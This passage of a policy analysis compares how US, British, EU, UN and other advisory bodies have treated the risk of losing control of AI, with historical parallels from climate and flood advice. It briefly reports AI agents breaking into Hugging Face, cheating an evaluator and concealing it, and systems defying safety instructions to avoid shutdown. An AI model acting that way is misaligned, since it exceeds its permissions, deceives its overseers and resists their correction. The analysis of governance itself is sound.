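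It is harder to say whether the advisers caused the order. Biden opened a PCAST meeting on AI in April 2023, six months before he signed the order, so the advisers could have influenced it. But he had also met company heads, and Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who led much of the work, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had given the president more to worry about. There is stronger evidence that the rights blueprint influenced the order, since the order cites it, but the blueprint did not discuss rogue AI.

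### The repeal and the Action Plan

Trump revoked the order, including its reporting duty, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told his science adviser, his AI adviser and his national security adviser to write a replacement policy. Kratsios, who now runs OSTP, produced it with Marco Rubio and the AI adviser, the investor David Sacks.

The president's advisers published an *AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It focused mostly on speeding up AI development by cutting rules and building more data centres. It did not discuss AI escaping human control as a danger to humanity, but it recommended research into how models work and how to control them, on the grounds that the armed forces can't rely on systems with unpredictable behaviour. It also recommended that the government test models for cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear risks, and tighten the screening of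 synthetic DNA. An official worried about loss of control could have supported most of these proposals. The plan did not propose requiring companies to report what they were training.

A year later the White House was still wary of such duties. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cyber security. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asked companies for about a month's access to new models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks secured the shorter period and kept the testing voluntary when others wanted it to be compulsory. He had left his White House job by then but was co-chair of PCAST.

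The early tasks under the June order went largely to security and finance officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists tasks for the Pentagon, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cyber defence agency CISA, among others.

OSTP's main document that summer was the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which Congress requires after each new national security strategy. It names AI and autonomy, submarines, and space as three priorities for winning wars. The strategy begins with a list of challenges facing American technology, such as foreign theft, fragile supply chains and excessive regulation. The list includes "significant uncertainty" about what some fast-moving technologies will mean for national security, but it does not include an AI system that its operators cannot control. OSTP issued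 the strategy in August, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Such a strategy takes months to write and clear, so the omission may reflect slow drafting as much as lack of concern.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's interest was more visible in September, when he talked of using the Justice Department to watch the industry, but he settled for something milder. On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX) signed a one-page accord at the White House promising internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign.

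On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In 2016 OSTP reserved "superintelligence" for machines far beyond any human, but the government now uses almost the same word for chatbots. This could make warnings harder to express, because when an official writes that superintelligence might be dangerous, readers may not know whether the official means today's software or something far more capable.

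The order gave Kratsios 60 days to draft a legal definition, so it was due on 28 November (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Eight days later, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that the meaning of the term was still causing confusion. Trump's remark that "Sometimes it might be too super" hinted at caution.

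In early October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, who runs research at the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, the government's head of personnel. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no budget or legal powers of its own. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Ferguson is also investigating two of the companies the Force deals with, OpenAI and Anthropic.

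The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, which would end on 12 February 2027. It told companies that late reporting of incidents "will not be tolerated", and Michael is to build a system for receiving the reports. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

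On 3 December the six companies agreed to some dates:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

AI labs' promises to hire safety auditors are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined a model.

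### PCAST's report on AI risk

At its October meeting, the Force also agreed to commission a report from PCAST. The announcement, first seen by Gold (2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), named three areas: cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

The third could include anything from AI that evades shutdown to who pays when a model breaks the law. If PCAST takes it seriously, this will be the most direct advice on loss of control that a presidential science panel has given. But the advice will come too late to have led to the accord, which the White House set out before it asked for the report. PCAST seems to have no separate public deadline, and no report had appeared by 6 December. If PCAST takes the Force's full 120 days, the companies will have set their minimum standards twelve days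 before the advice arrives.

The report could still influence AI regulation, since the Force has not yet made its recommendations to Trump. Kupor has suggested that different agencies might each regulate part of AI. A clear account of which controls fail, and how often, would help whoever drafts the rules.

### Who sits on PCAST?

Trump re-created the panel in January 2025 but appointed nobody for 14 months. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) named the first 13 members on 25 March 2026. Kratsios and Sacks are co-chairs. The 13 were mostly technology executives and investors, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen. John Martinis, a physicist who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize, was the closest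 to an academic.

People from three of the six companies that signed the accord are advising on whether such companies can control their models. Kupor, who helps lead the body that commissioned the report, used to be a managing partner at Andreessen's firm.

PCAST has had members from industry before. Su was also on Biden's panel, as were senior scientists from Microsoft and Nvidia. But many of Biden's roughly 30 appointees were university researchers who could outvote or at least embarrass the executives, and the current panel lacks that balance.

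Conflict-of-interest rules place only limited restrictions on these advisers. Federal law makes it a crime for government employees, including most expert members of advisory panels, to take part in a specific matter that affects their own finances. This would stop Huang from advising on a contract with Nvidia. A general report on AI risk probably falls outside the rule because it affects the whole industry, and a further exemption covers panel members whose employer is affected only as one of a class. Officials can also grant waivers when they need a member's expertise badly enough. Members' financial disclosures are usually confidential. A separate law requires federal advisory panels to be fairly balanced in their points of view, but the president's staff decide what balance means for this panel.

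### Can the industry judge itself?

There is a serious argument for asking company leaders for advice, because they see models months before anyone else and learn of incidents that never become public. Technology also changes quickly. Kupor said in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) that it would be a mistake to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build regulation on it. He and other officials also think self-policing has legal force, because a company that misleads its investors about an audit can face action under securities law.

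The securities argument has some merit, since fear of shareholder lawsuits does make boards focus. But securities law protects people who bought shares. If a company honestly warned investors that its model might escape and the model then escaped, shareholders would have little to complain about, and everyone else would have no claim under that law.

The argument from knowledge has a different weakness, which is that much of the relevant knowledge belongs to the people who test models, while a chief executive gets a summary. No one from OpenAI or Anthropic was among the first 13 members, although those companies had the best-documented incidents of 2026. The panel therefore has the industry's financial interests but lacks some of its most useful experience. Several members also compete with the companies whose failures they will discuss, and they could exaggerate a rival's problem as easily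 as play down their own.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, is sympathetic to self-regulation but thinks nobody will trust the six companies if they alone define safety. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he expects that, left to themselves, they would measure three things: whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in cyber, biology and chemistry, and how controllable it is. PCAST's three areas are close to that list, but the announcement did not name AI that develops itself. Independent researchers worry about the same dangers, so the overlap does not show that the companies wrote the remit. The omission matters more, because Britain's AI Security Institute had just warned its prime minister about recursive self-improvement by the end of November.

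Nguyen models his remedy on the industry body that regulates American brokers. It has thousands of members and public-interest directors, so a few firms cannot easily capture it. He would add hospitals, banks, government laboratories and public-interest groups to the six AI companies, and let a national laboratory help choose what to measure. PCAST could do something similar for its report at little cost by taking evidence in public, as OSTP did in 2016, from people with no financial stake in the result.

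### How closely do the advisers follow the president?

Kratsios led OSTP in July 2025, when its plan treated control as a problem of military reliability, and in August 2026, when its strategy stressed battlefield advantage. He was still there in October, when the other panel he co-chairs received a request to study model control. The president's interest had changed while the science adviser stayed the same, which suggests that the president's interest prompted the request. Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying, "The president asked that a group be put together."

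This isn't proof, because the summer's incidents could have alarmed Kratsios and Trump separately. Trump's opinion also isn't independent of his staff's. Curi reports that Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had been pressing for some oversight behind the scenes, while Sacks and Michael were wary of anything that might slow development. So advisers probably did help to persuade the president, but these two weren't science advisers, and the best-placed person on the science side was arguing the other way.

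If attention depended entirely on the president, each new one would start from nothing. That has not happened:

| Work | Origin | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| National AI research plan, with safety as a priority | Obama, 2016 | Trump updated it in 2019 and Biden in 2023 |
| OSTP's legal duty to coordinate AI research | Congress, 2021 | Still law |
| AI rights blueprint | Biden's OSTP, 2022 | Trump's OSTP dropped it |
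| Compulsory reports on large training runs | Biden, 2023 | Trump repealed the order in 2025 |
| Federal AI testing centre | Biden, 2023 | Trump kept it and changed its name |
| Screening of synthetic DNA | Biden's OSTP, 2024 | Trump ordered a revision in 2025, and his Action Plan backed stronger screening |

The work that lasted either had a law behind it or served more than one purpose. For example, a president concerned only with competing against China still wants to know whether a model can design a weapon. The rights blueprint and the reporting duty met neither condition, and companies had reason to lobby against the reporting duty because it burdened them. A research programme or testing team can therefore outlast the presidency in which it began, but a president who dislikes a rule made by executive order can revoke it.

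The government's AI testing centre has survived, but in a limited form. Biden's AI Safety Institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Commerce Department, which houses it, has run voluntary reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the government can still test what the companies build. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that White House officials recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of their offices as well. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). These closer ties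 could get test results to the president faster, but they also make it easier for the White House to withhold the centre's findings. Outsiders can't tell which is happening while the centre publishes nothing.

### Why is the intelligence director in charge?

Clayton has some advantages over Kratsios. He oversees agencies that track foreign hackers and can handle secret information, and companies may be more willing to report a break-in to somebody who can keep it confidential. He also isn't a career intelligence officer, and as a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, he knows how to supervise an industry that partly supervises itself. Because Ferguson and Kupor lead the Force with him, only half of its leadership comes from intelligence and defence.

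The choice still reflects how the White House sees the problem. Intelligence officials look for adversaries, but a model that misleads its testers has no foreign sponsor. Finding out why it misleads them requires researchers with access to its training. The Pentagon also wants AI for its own use. Michael, one of the Force's vice chairs, is a major buyer of the technology and will also receive reports of its failures. He has a reason to act on faults that make a weapon unreliable, but less reason to recommend a pause.

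OSTP is still involved. Kratsios attended the December meeting, and PCAST gives him a way to influence the Force's conclusions. But he contributes a definition and a report, while Clayton and Michael run the dealings with companies and the incident system. In Britain, the body that tests the models could write to the prime minister in its own name about loss of control, and MPs could read the letter the next day. In the United States, a similar letter would have to go from a testing centre that no longer publishes, or from a panel of executives, to an intelligence director whose group reports to the president's chief of staff.

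## What have parliamentary offices and advisers in other countries done?

An office that serves a legislature can publish findings that a president or prime minister would not want published. The US Congress had a dedicated science and technology office until 1995, and several legislatures have one today, but much of these offices' recent work on AI concerns particular uses or nearer-term effects. Outside Britain, some of the bluntest official advice on losing control of AI has come from a new United Nations panel, but governments are not required to respond to it.

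### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Kunkle (1995) concludes in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* that Congress mainly wanted technical advice from outside the executive branch. Neither party could control the office alone, because its governing board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties (OTA, *Annual Report to the Congress*, 1996).

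The law let committees, the board or the director (after consulting the board) start a study. Vary Coates, who had worked at OTA, wrote in The Scientist that in practice every project answered a committee's request. Staff then recruited a panel of outside experts and interested groups, reviewed the research and sent drafts out for comment. This often took a year or two. The final report set out policy options and their likely consequences but did not recommend one. OTA released it to Congress and the public at the same time, so a committee chair could not suppress an unwelcome result.

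OTA sometimes assessed technology that did not exist yet. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote a background paper for it on Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space, and concluded that a near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn. OTA asked outside experts to review it, then stood by it, and Congress continued to fund the programme. Carter could rely on known physics, such as how much energy a laser needs to destroy a missile. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for loss of control over AI, so an OTA study of it would probably have reported a range of expert opinion, much as GO-Science's did in 2023.

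OTA closed in September 1995, after Republicans won control of Congress and promised to cut its staff. The closure ended 200 jobs and saved $22 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995). Critics argued that OTA duplicated work done elsewhere, a worry that Kunkle traces to the debates over creating it. Some Republicans disagreed. One of them, Amo Houghton, paid tribute to OTA's staff in the House the day before the office closed (Houghton (1995), in *In Memoriam*).

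The encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* argues that because OTA presented itself as an objective source of information and not as an advocate, it was hard to defend against the claim that the much larger Congressional Research Service could do its job. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), credited the same neutrality with OTA's survival for two decades in a divided legislature. Both could be right, because an office that never takes sides makes few enemies but also has few members of Congress who will fight for its budget.

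Scholars found that OTA's influence was real but hard to trace. OTA produced about 750 reports, and Coates thought that only an occasional report had a clear impact. David Whiteman, a political scientist who followed OTA studies through congressional committees, distinguished between staff using a study to work out a position and staff using it to fill in or defend one they already had. The second use can improve a law, but it doesn't put a new danger on the agenda.

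According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. OTA's 1995 budget was worth about $37 million in 2019 dollars, or 6 per cent of what Congress gave the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2019.

### The Government Accountability Office's science team

GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has taken over part of OTA's job. It published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, about one a year, according to Sargent's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). In January 2019 it set up a dedicated science team, which published 32 more in its first six years. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) puts the team's staff at 49 in 2019 and a projected 175 in 2025, nearly as many as OTA had.

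GAO often starts an assessment on its own initiative, so that it can serve several committees at once. Its 2023 study of fusion energy, for example, was for four committees and eight individual members. Being able to start its own assessments is an advantage for work on long-term AI risk, because GAO doesn't have to wait for a committee chair to become worried.

GAO can also work faster than OTA did. It produces two-page "spotlights" in three months and answers some questions from members within a day. Speed matters a lot with AI. Over a two-year study, AI's time horizon (the length of the tasks it can complete) would grow about 11-fold if it doubled every seven months, and about 100-fold if it doubled every 3.6 months.

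Even a short paper can become outdated quickly. In September 2025, GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) reported policymakers' concerns about misuse, unintended consequences and lost jobs from AI agents. It described the agents as limited to specific purposes, such as software development, but ten months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Most of GAO's other recent work on AI addresses different questions. In May 2026 GAO published a framework for comparing America's AI capabilities with those of other countries. It began a technology assessment of AI and cyber security the same month, according to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, a project listing from a network of parliamentary technology offices. The team plans to examine how AI has changed what attackers can do and how it helps defenders. Both subjects matter for severe risk, but neither study is mainly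 about AI that resists its operators.

GAO's science staff gave more than 90 quick consultations in 2024, and by February 2025 they had answered every congressional request on science and technology. These figures are good evidence that legislators want this work, but they don't show whether it changed any law or budget.

GAO's audits are more likely than its technology assessments to get a response from agencies. Agencies agreed with all four recommendations in GAO's audit of how they buy AI. In another audit, on AI and privacy, GAO made two recommendations to the White House budget office, which sent no comments on the draft. Agencies must by law tell Congress what they have done about such recommendations. A technology assessment normally offers options instead, as OTA's did, so agencies have nothing to accept or reject. If GAO wanted an official response on loss of control, it might do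 better to audit how the government tests AI models than to write a study of the danger.

### Westminster and the European Parliament

The board of Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) chooses the subjects POST covers, and its briefings summarise evidence without recommending a policy. POST's 2025 work on AI included briefings on mental health care. When the House of Lords debated loss of control of AI in January 2026, the House of Lords Library, rather than POST, briefed the members. The Library writes papers for scheduled debates.

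Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, asked what the UK government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. He quoted the head of MI5, who had warned that autonomous AI systems might in future evade human control. Fairfax called the arrival of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity", according to Hansard (2026).

The House of Lords Library told peers that AISI had found improvements in some of the abilities AI would need to evade human control. AISI had published that finding only three weeks before the debate. The Library supplied this evidence only after somebody else had chosen the topic, which again fits Kingdon's account of how specialists matter. The debate counts as policy attention at the level of mention, since this kind of debate ends without a vote.

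The European Parliament has a Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, known as STOA. Its members are MEPs, who choose the topics and usually pay outside researchers to write the studies. It isn't clear that STOA's work has affected how the EU treats severe AI risk. The EU's main response is the AI Act of 2024, which requires the developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Its preamble mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves. ChatGPT was in the news when MEPs added the rules for general-purpose models, and that attention is a simpler explanation for the rules than a STOA study. Anything STOA published in 2025 or 2026 came too late to shape the original law.

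The AI Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then use its legal powers to investigate, but it is not required to act. Few scientific advisers have such a direct link to a regulator.

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, has mostly helped with the technical side of the Act, such as measuring what a model can do. Some outside researchers think Europe needs much more. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a study written with RAND Europe and several universities, found that European institutions had limited awareness of progress in the most advanced AI. Its researchers thought artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

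The study recommended that the Commission's president order a report on preparing for such AI, with the authority and urgency of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. The comparison is sensible because Draghi was a former prime minister and central banker whom the president had asked for advice, so officials had to take his report more seriously than they would a technical paper from the Joint Research Centre.

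### Canada, India, Singapore and China

Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight office, has rated how likely its possible futures are, which GO-Science declined to do. For *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), it asked several hundred people inside and outside government to rate 35 disruptions by likelihood and impact. "Artificial intelligence runs wild" came in the top ten. The phrase covered AI that spreads faster than society can adapt, so the result is not a forecast of loss of control. Canada announced C$50 million for an AI safety institute in April 2024, at about the time the ratings appeared, so the ratings probably did not cause that decision.

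In India, advice and policy have been more closely connected. The Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, chaired the advisory group that oversaw early work on national AI guidelines, which the government released in November 2025. The guidelines list loss of control as a risk but conclude that existing laws are enough for now. India's advisers therefore played a real part in the decision to wait, which is also what OSTP had advised in the United States in 2016.

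Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures is part of the Prime Minister's Office, and much of what it writes is for officials. It has not published a well-known study of long-term AI risk. The country's main document on the subject, the Singapore Consensus, came out of a conference of AI researchers.

Chinese leaders also get much of their expert advice in private. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, an AI professor from Xi'an, lectured the Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party. Xi Jinping told the session that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems for risk warning and emergency response. State media reported Xi's remarks but not the full lecture, so outsiders can't tell whether Zheng raised the risk of losing control of AI, or whether Xi had decided what to say before hearing him.

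China's published technical advice is more explicit. In 2024 a national standards committee issued an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control from people. A second version followed in 2025. The framework is not binding, but it shows that the fear of losing control extends beyond British and American researchers, and that Chinese officials had put it in writing well before the incidents of 2026.

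### How the UN panel works

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms. The panel reviews existing research and writes one report a year, plus shorter briefs when it thinks they are necessary. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its reports must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The panel is not allowed to cover military AI, which is a large gap because armed forces may be among the first to give AI systems control over weapons.

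Anyone could apply to join the panel. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a list of 40. No more than two could share a nationality or employer, and all had to disclose conflicts of interest. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, but each country has only two members, so the panel represents the people AI will affect better than the people who build it.

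In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of a science panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The votes against came from Paraguay and the United States, the government with the most power over the leading AI companies. Lauren Lovelace, a US diplomat, called the panel, which had not yet written anything, "a significant overreach" and said its selection lacked transparency. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member.

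Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, thinks bodies like the UN's AI panel need both scientific independence and political legitimacy, and decline if they lose the balance between them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he cites climate change and biodiversity as areas where a good balance has led governments to act together. The AI panel has so far leaned towards independence because, as with the International AI Safety Report, its text doesn't need government approval.

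National science offices have no formal role. Governments could nominate candidates, but members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Any connections are through individual members. Balaraman Ravindran, the Indian member, chaired the committee that drafted the final version of India's guidelines, but the British member, Sonia Livingstone, is an expert on children and digital technology and doesn't work for GO-Science or AISI.

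Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so similar warnings from the panel and the report are not two independent opinions.

### What the UN panel has found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, about four months after its first meeting. Much of the report concerns inequality between countries, languages that AI handles badly, disinformation and harm to children. But the report also warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel found that people lacked reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that AI systems had broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down.

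The panel's 40 members broadly agreed on the report, although none had to endorse every point. They include economists, lawyers and social scientists as well as people who study AI safety, so their agreement is more informative than GO-Science's 2023 finding that it could not rule out an existential threat. Their agreement is weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

The panel described an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. McLean had faced the same problem in 2023, as had Beckstead and Ord in 2014. The panel thought the problem was serious but not insurmountable. Its suggestions for getting some of this evidence sooner included tracking systems after release, collecting incident reports and giving independent testers deeper access to models.

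The panel is probably most useful to governments that have no testers of their own. It cited a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main international discussions of AI governance. An official in one of those countries can't ask AISI to test a model, and without the panel may have to rely on companies or foreign governments for technical advice.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, was about the break-in at Hugging Face. The panel reported that OpenAI's agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and that no person directed the individual steps. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but argued that stopping these agents did not show that people would keep control of more capable ones. It also said that no single company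 or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern, which is a strong argument for sharing incident reports internationally.

The panel defined loss of control broadly, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The agents at Hugging Face came much closer to meeting this definition than the stricter one in the International AI Safety Report. A reader who compares the two documents could therefore think the danger had grown more than it had.

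The brief came out on 21 September, about two months after the break-in, as world leaders gathered in New York. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI went further in the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), saying that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". But it also acknowledged that the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cyber security. One incident involving such lapses is good evidence that agents can pursue goals nobody gave them, but it can't show that safeguards in general are failing.

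Several heads of state called that month for control of the most advanced AI, and six American companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. The brief came early enough to have had some influence on the accord, but there is no clear record that it did. The break-in is a better explanation for both the calls and the accord, since every government could read about it in the news.

### Who can start a study, and who must reply?

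| Body | Who may start a study | Is it published? | Must anyone reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA (1972–1995) | Committees, the board, or the director after consulting the board | Yes | No |
| GAO's science team | Congress or GAO itself | Yes | Not to a technology assessment, but agencies must report on audit recommendations |
| POST | Its board | Yes | No |
| STOA | Its panel of MEPs | Yes | No |
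| Scientific panel under the EU's AI Act | The panel, by sending an alert | Not necessarily | No, but the Commission may investigate |
| UN panel | The panel, for thematic briefs | Yes | No |

The freedom to start a study without being asked matters most when a risk is new, because few politicians will ask about something they have not heard of. GAO and the UN panel have that freedom. OTA's director had some of it, but the office depended so heavily on committees for support that waiting for their requests was safer.

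Publication is the easiest of the three to achieve, and it lets journalists and opposition politicians use the advice even if the government ignores it. A duty to reply is much rarer. It would leave a record of why ministers had rejected a warning, though it would not force the government to agree. That record is often missing when people later ask whether the advice made a difference.

A legislature can get the government to answer its recommendations without changing the law. By convention, the British government responds to a House of Commons select committee report within about two months. A committee could therefore take up a Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) briefing on loss of control over AI, add recommendations, and get a response that POST could not get by itself.

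The UN has a weaker process, in which the panel presents its annual report to governments at a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. At the second meeting, in New York in 2027, the co-chairs are to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities. Governments could leave loss of control out of these understandings, but they would at least have to negotiate them after hearing the panel's first full report.

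## What happened when such offices warned of climate change, floods and pandemics?

American science advisers wrote about global warming in 1965, 1977 and 1979, but Congress did not pass a substantial law to cut emissions until 2022. A 2004 flooding study by Britain's Foresight programme, which later became part of GO-Science, got a faster response, with spending rising within four years. Pandemic planning went further than either, with stockpiles, exercises and a national strategy, but failed in 2020. Advice on AI is too recent to judge over decades, so these older warnings help show what advice about a slow or uncertain danger achieves.

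### Climate change

In November 1965 Lyndon Johnson released *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a report by the President's Science Advisory Committee on pollution of every kind. A group led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle wrote its appendix on carbon dioxide. The group had about 15,000 measurements from Hawaii and the South Pole, which showed that carbon dioxide in the air had risen by 1.36 per cent in five years. Roughly half of the carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels was staying in the air.

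Revelle's group was much less sure what this would do. They calculated that a 25 per cent rise in carbon dioxide could warm the surface by 0.6°C to 4°C, and said they could not yet make a useful prediction. They asked for decades of further measurement and for research into deliberately cooling the planet, but did not suggest burning less fuel. One possible method of cooling was to float reflective particles on the sea, at a cost of about $500 million a year.

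Johnson told departments to consider the report and reply to him. He had already mentioned carbon dioxide in a message to Congress that February, so he could not have got the subject from the report. But Revelle had raised it in another White House committee in 1964, and Hudson (2025), in *60 years ago today, the first US government report to warn about*, thinks that Revelle wrote Johnson's words. If so, Revelle had more influence than his report did. Hudson quotes the scholars David Hart and David Victor, who concluded that the report "seems to have made little substantive impression on policymakers".

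One reason was that no agency was responsible for climate. The Weather Bureau forecast the weather, and the Environmental Protection Agency, created in 1970, dealt mainly with smog and other threats to health, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026), a history of federal climate research. The science also seemed contradictory. In January 1970 the White House Office of Science and Technology (1970), OSTP's predecessor, told Richard Nixon's aide Daniel Patrick Moynihan that some "doom-sayers" expected an ice age and others a flood. The office asked the head of a weather agency to look into it. Edward David, who soon became the office's head, authorised a plan to monitor the climate, but the government never carried it out, according to Inside Climate News' *Nixon Advisers' Climate Research Plan* (2024). David later joined Exxon, where he approved a project to collect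 measurements from an oil tanker.

Jimmy Carter got a blunter warning on 7 July 1977 from his science adviser, Frank Press. In a one-page memo, *Release of Fossil CO2 and the Possibility of a Catastrophic Climate Change* (1977), Press estimated that carbon dioxide could reach 1.5 to 2 times its pre-industrial level within 60 years and warm the planet by 0.5°C to 5°C. (Carbon dioxide has already reached about 1.5 times its pre-industrial level.) He warned that the problem "could grow out of control" because the world could not give up fossil fuels quickly once the effects were obvious. Yet he advised against emergency limits on fuel. He wanted Carter to take the risk into account in long-term energy plans, rely more on nuclear power and fund research into solar and other renewable energy. OSTP also preferred research to restrictions in its 2016 advice on superintelligence, but Press thought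 climate change should already affect the government's plans.

Press then asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the science. Nine researchers under the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days in July 1979 and produced the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), usually called the Charney report. They limited themselves to a question they could answer, which was how well anyone could predict the effect on the climate if carbon dioxide rose on a known schedule. They estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause 1.5°C to 4.5°C of warming, a range that UN climate scientists were still using in 2013. They warned that the oceans could delay visible warming. In the foreword, Verner Suomi, whose board oversaw the study, wrote that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

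That same month Carter proposed spending $88 billion on making liquid fuel from coal and shale, which would release more carbon dioxide than ordinary oil. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) reports that in April 1980 Press complained that another White House office was about to alarm the public over hazards "so speculative and uncertain". In 1977 he had told Carter that the evidence had moved beyond speculation. The evidence had not weakened since then, but the energy crisis had worsened.

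Congress compromised in June 1980 by setting up a corporation to produce two million barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1992 and ordering the Academy to study carbon dioxide for three years. OSTP provided an initial $250,000 and took until June 1981 to approve the rest of the money. The Academy's panel concluded in 1983 that there was "reason for concern, but not panic", and recommended more monitoring and research.

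Some historians accuse the panel's chairman, William Nierenberg, of playing down his colleagues' fears. Nierenberg's son and his co-authors reply that the whole panel agreed with the report, and that even the more worried scientists of the time rarely called for big changes in policy. The American Institute of Physics history supports the second point, reporting that nobody of consequence proposed regulating emissions in the late 1970s. For 20 years scientists mostly asked for more research, and that was mostly what they got, so presidents did not simply ignore them.

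The hot summer of 1988 changed climate politics more than any of the reports had. As drought dried up the Mississippi, the NASA scientist James Hansen told reporters that the greenhouse effect had arrived. Members of Congress introduced a record number of climate bills, and governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that year.

### Floods

David King, then Britain's chief scientific adviser, launched Foresight's *Future Flooding* on 22 April 2004. For the report, about 45 senior scientists used scenarios and a computer model of the whole country to estimate flood risk up to 2100. In the worst scenario, the annual cost of flooding rose about 20-fold.

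Defra, the environment department responsible for flood policy in England, sponsored the study from the start, according to Foresight's *Flood and Coastal Defence Mid-term Review*. The scientists estimated that new engineering would cost $39 billion to $133 billion by the 2080s, Water Power Magazine reported. A government could pay for this by adding $17.7 million to $53.2 million to its annual budget every year. A finance ministry could consider that increase without accepting any particular forecast for 2080. Foresight then published an action plan that gave each task an owner and a completion date.

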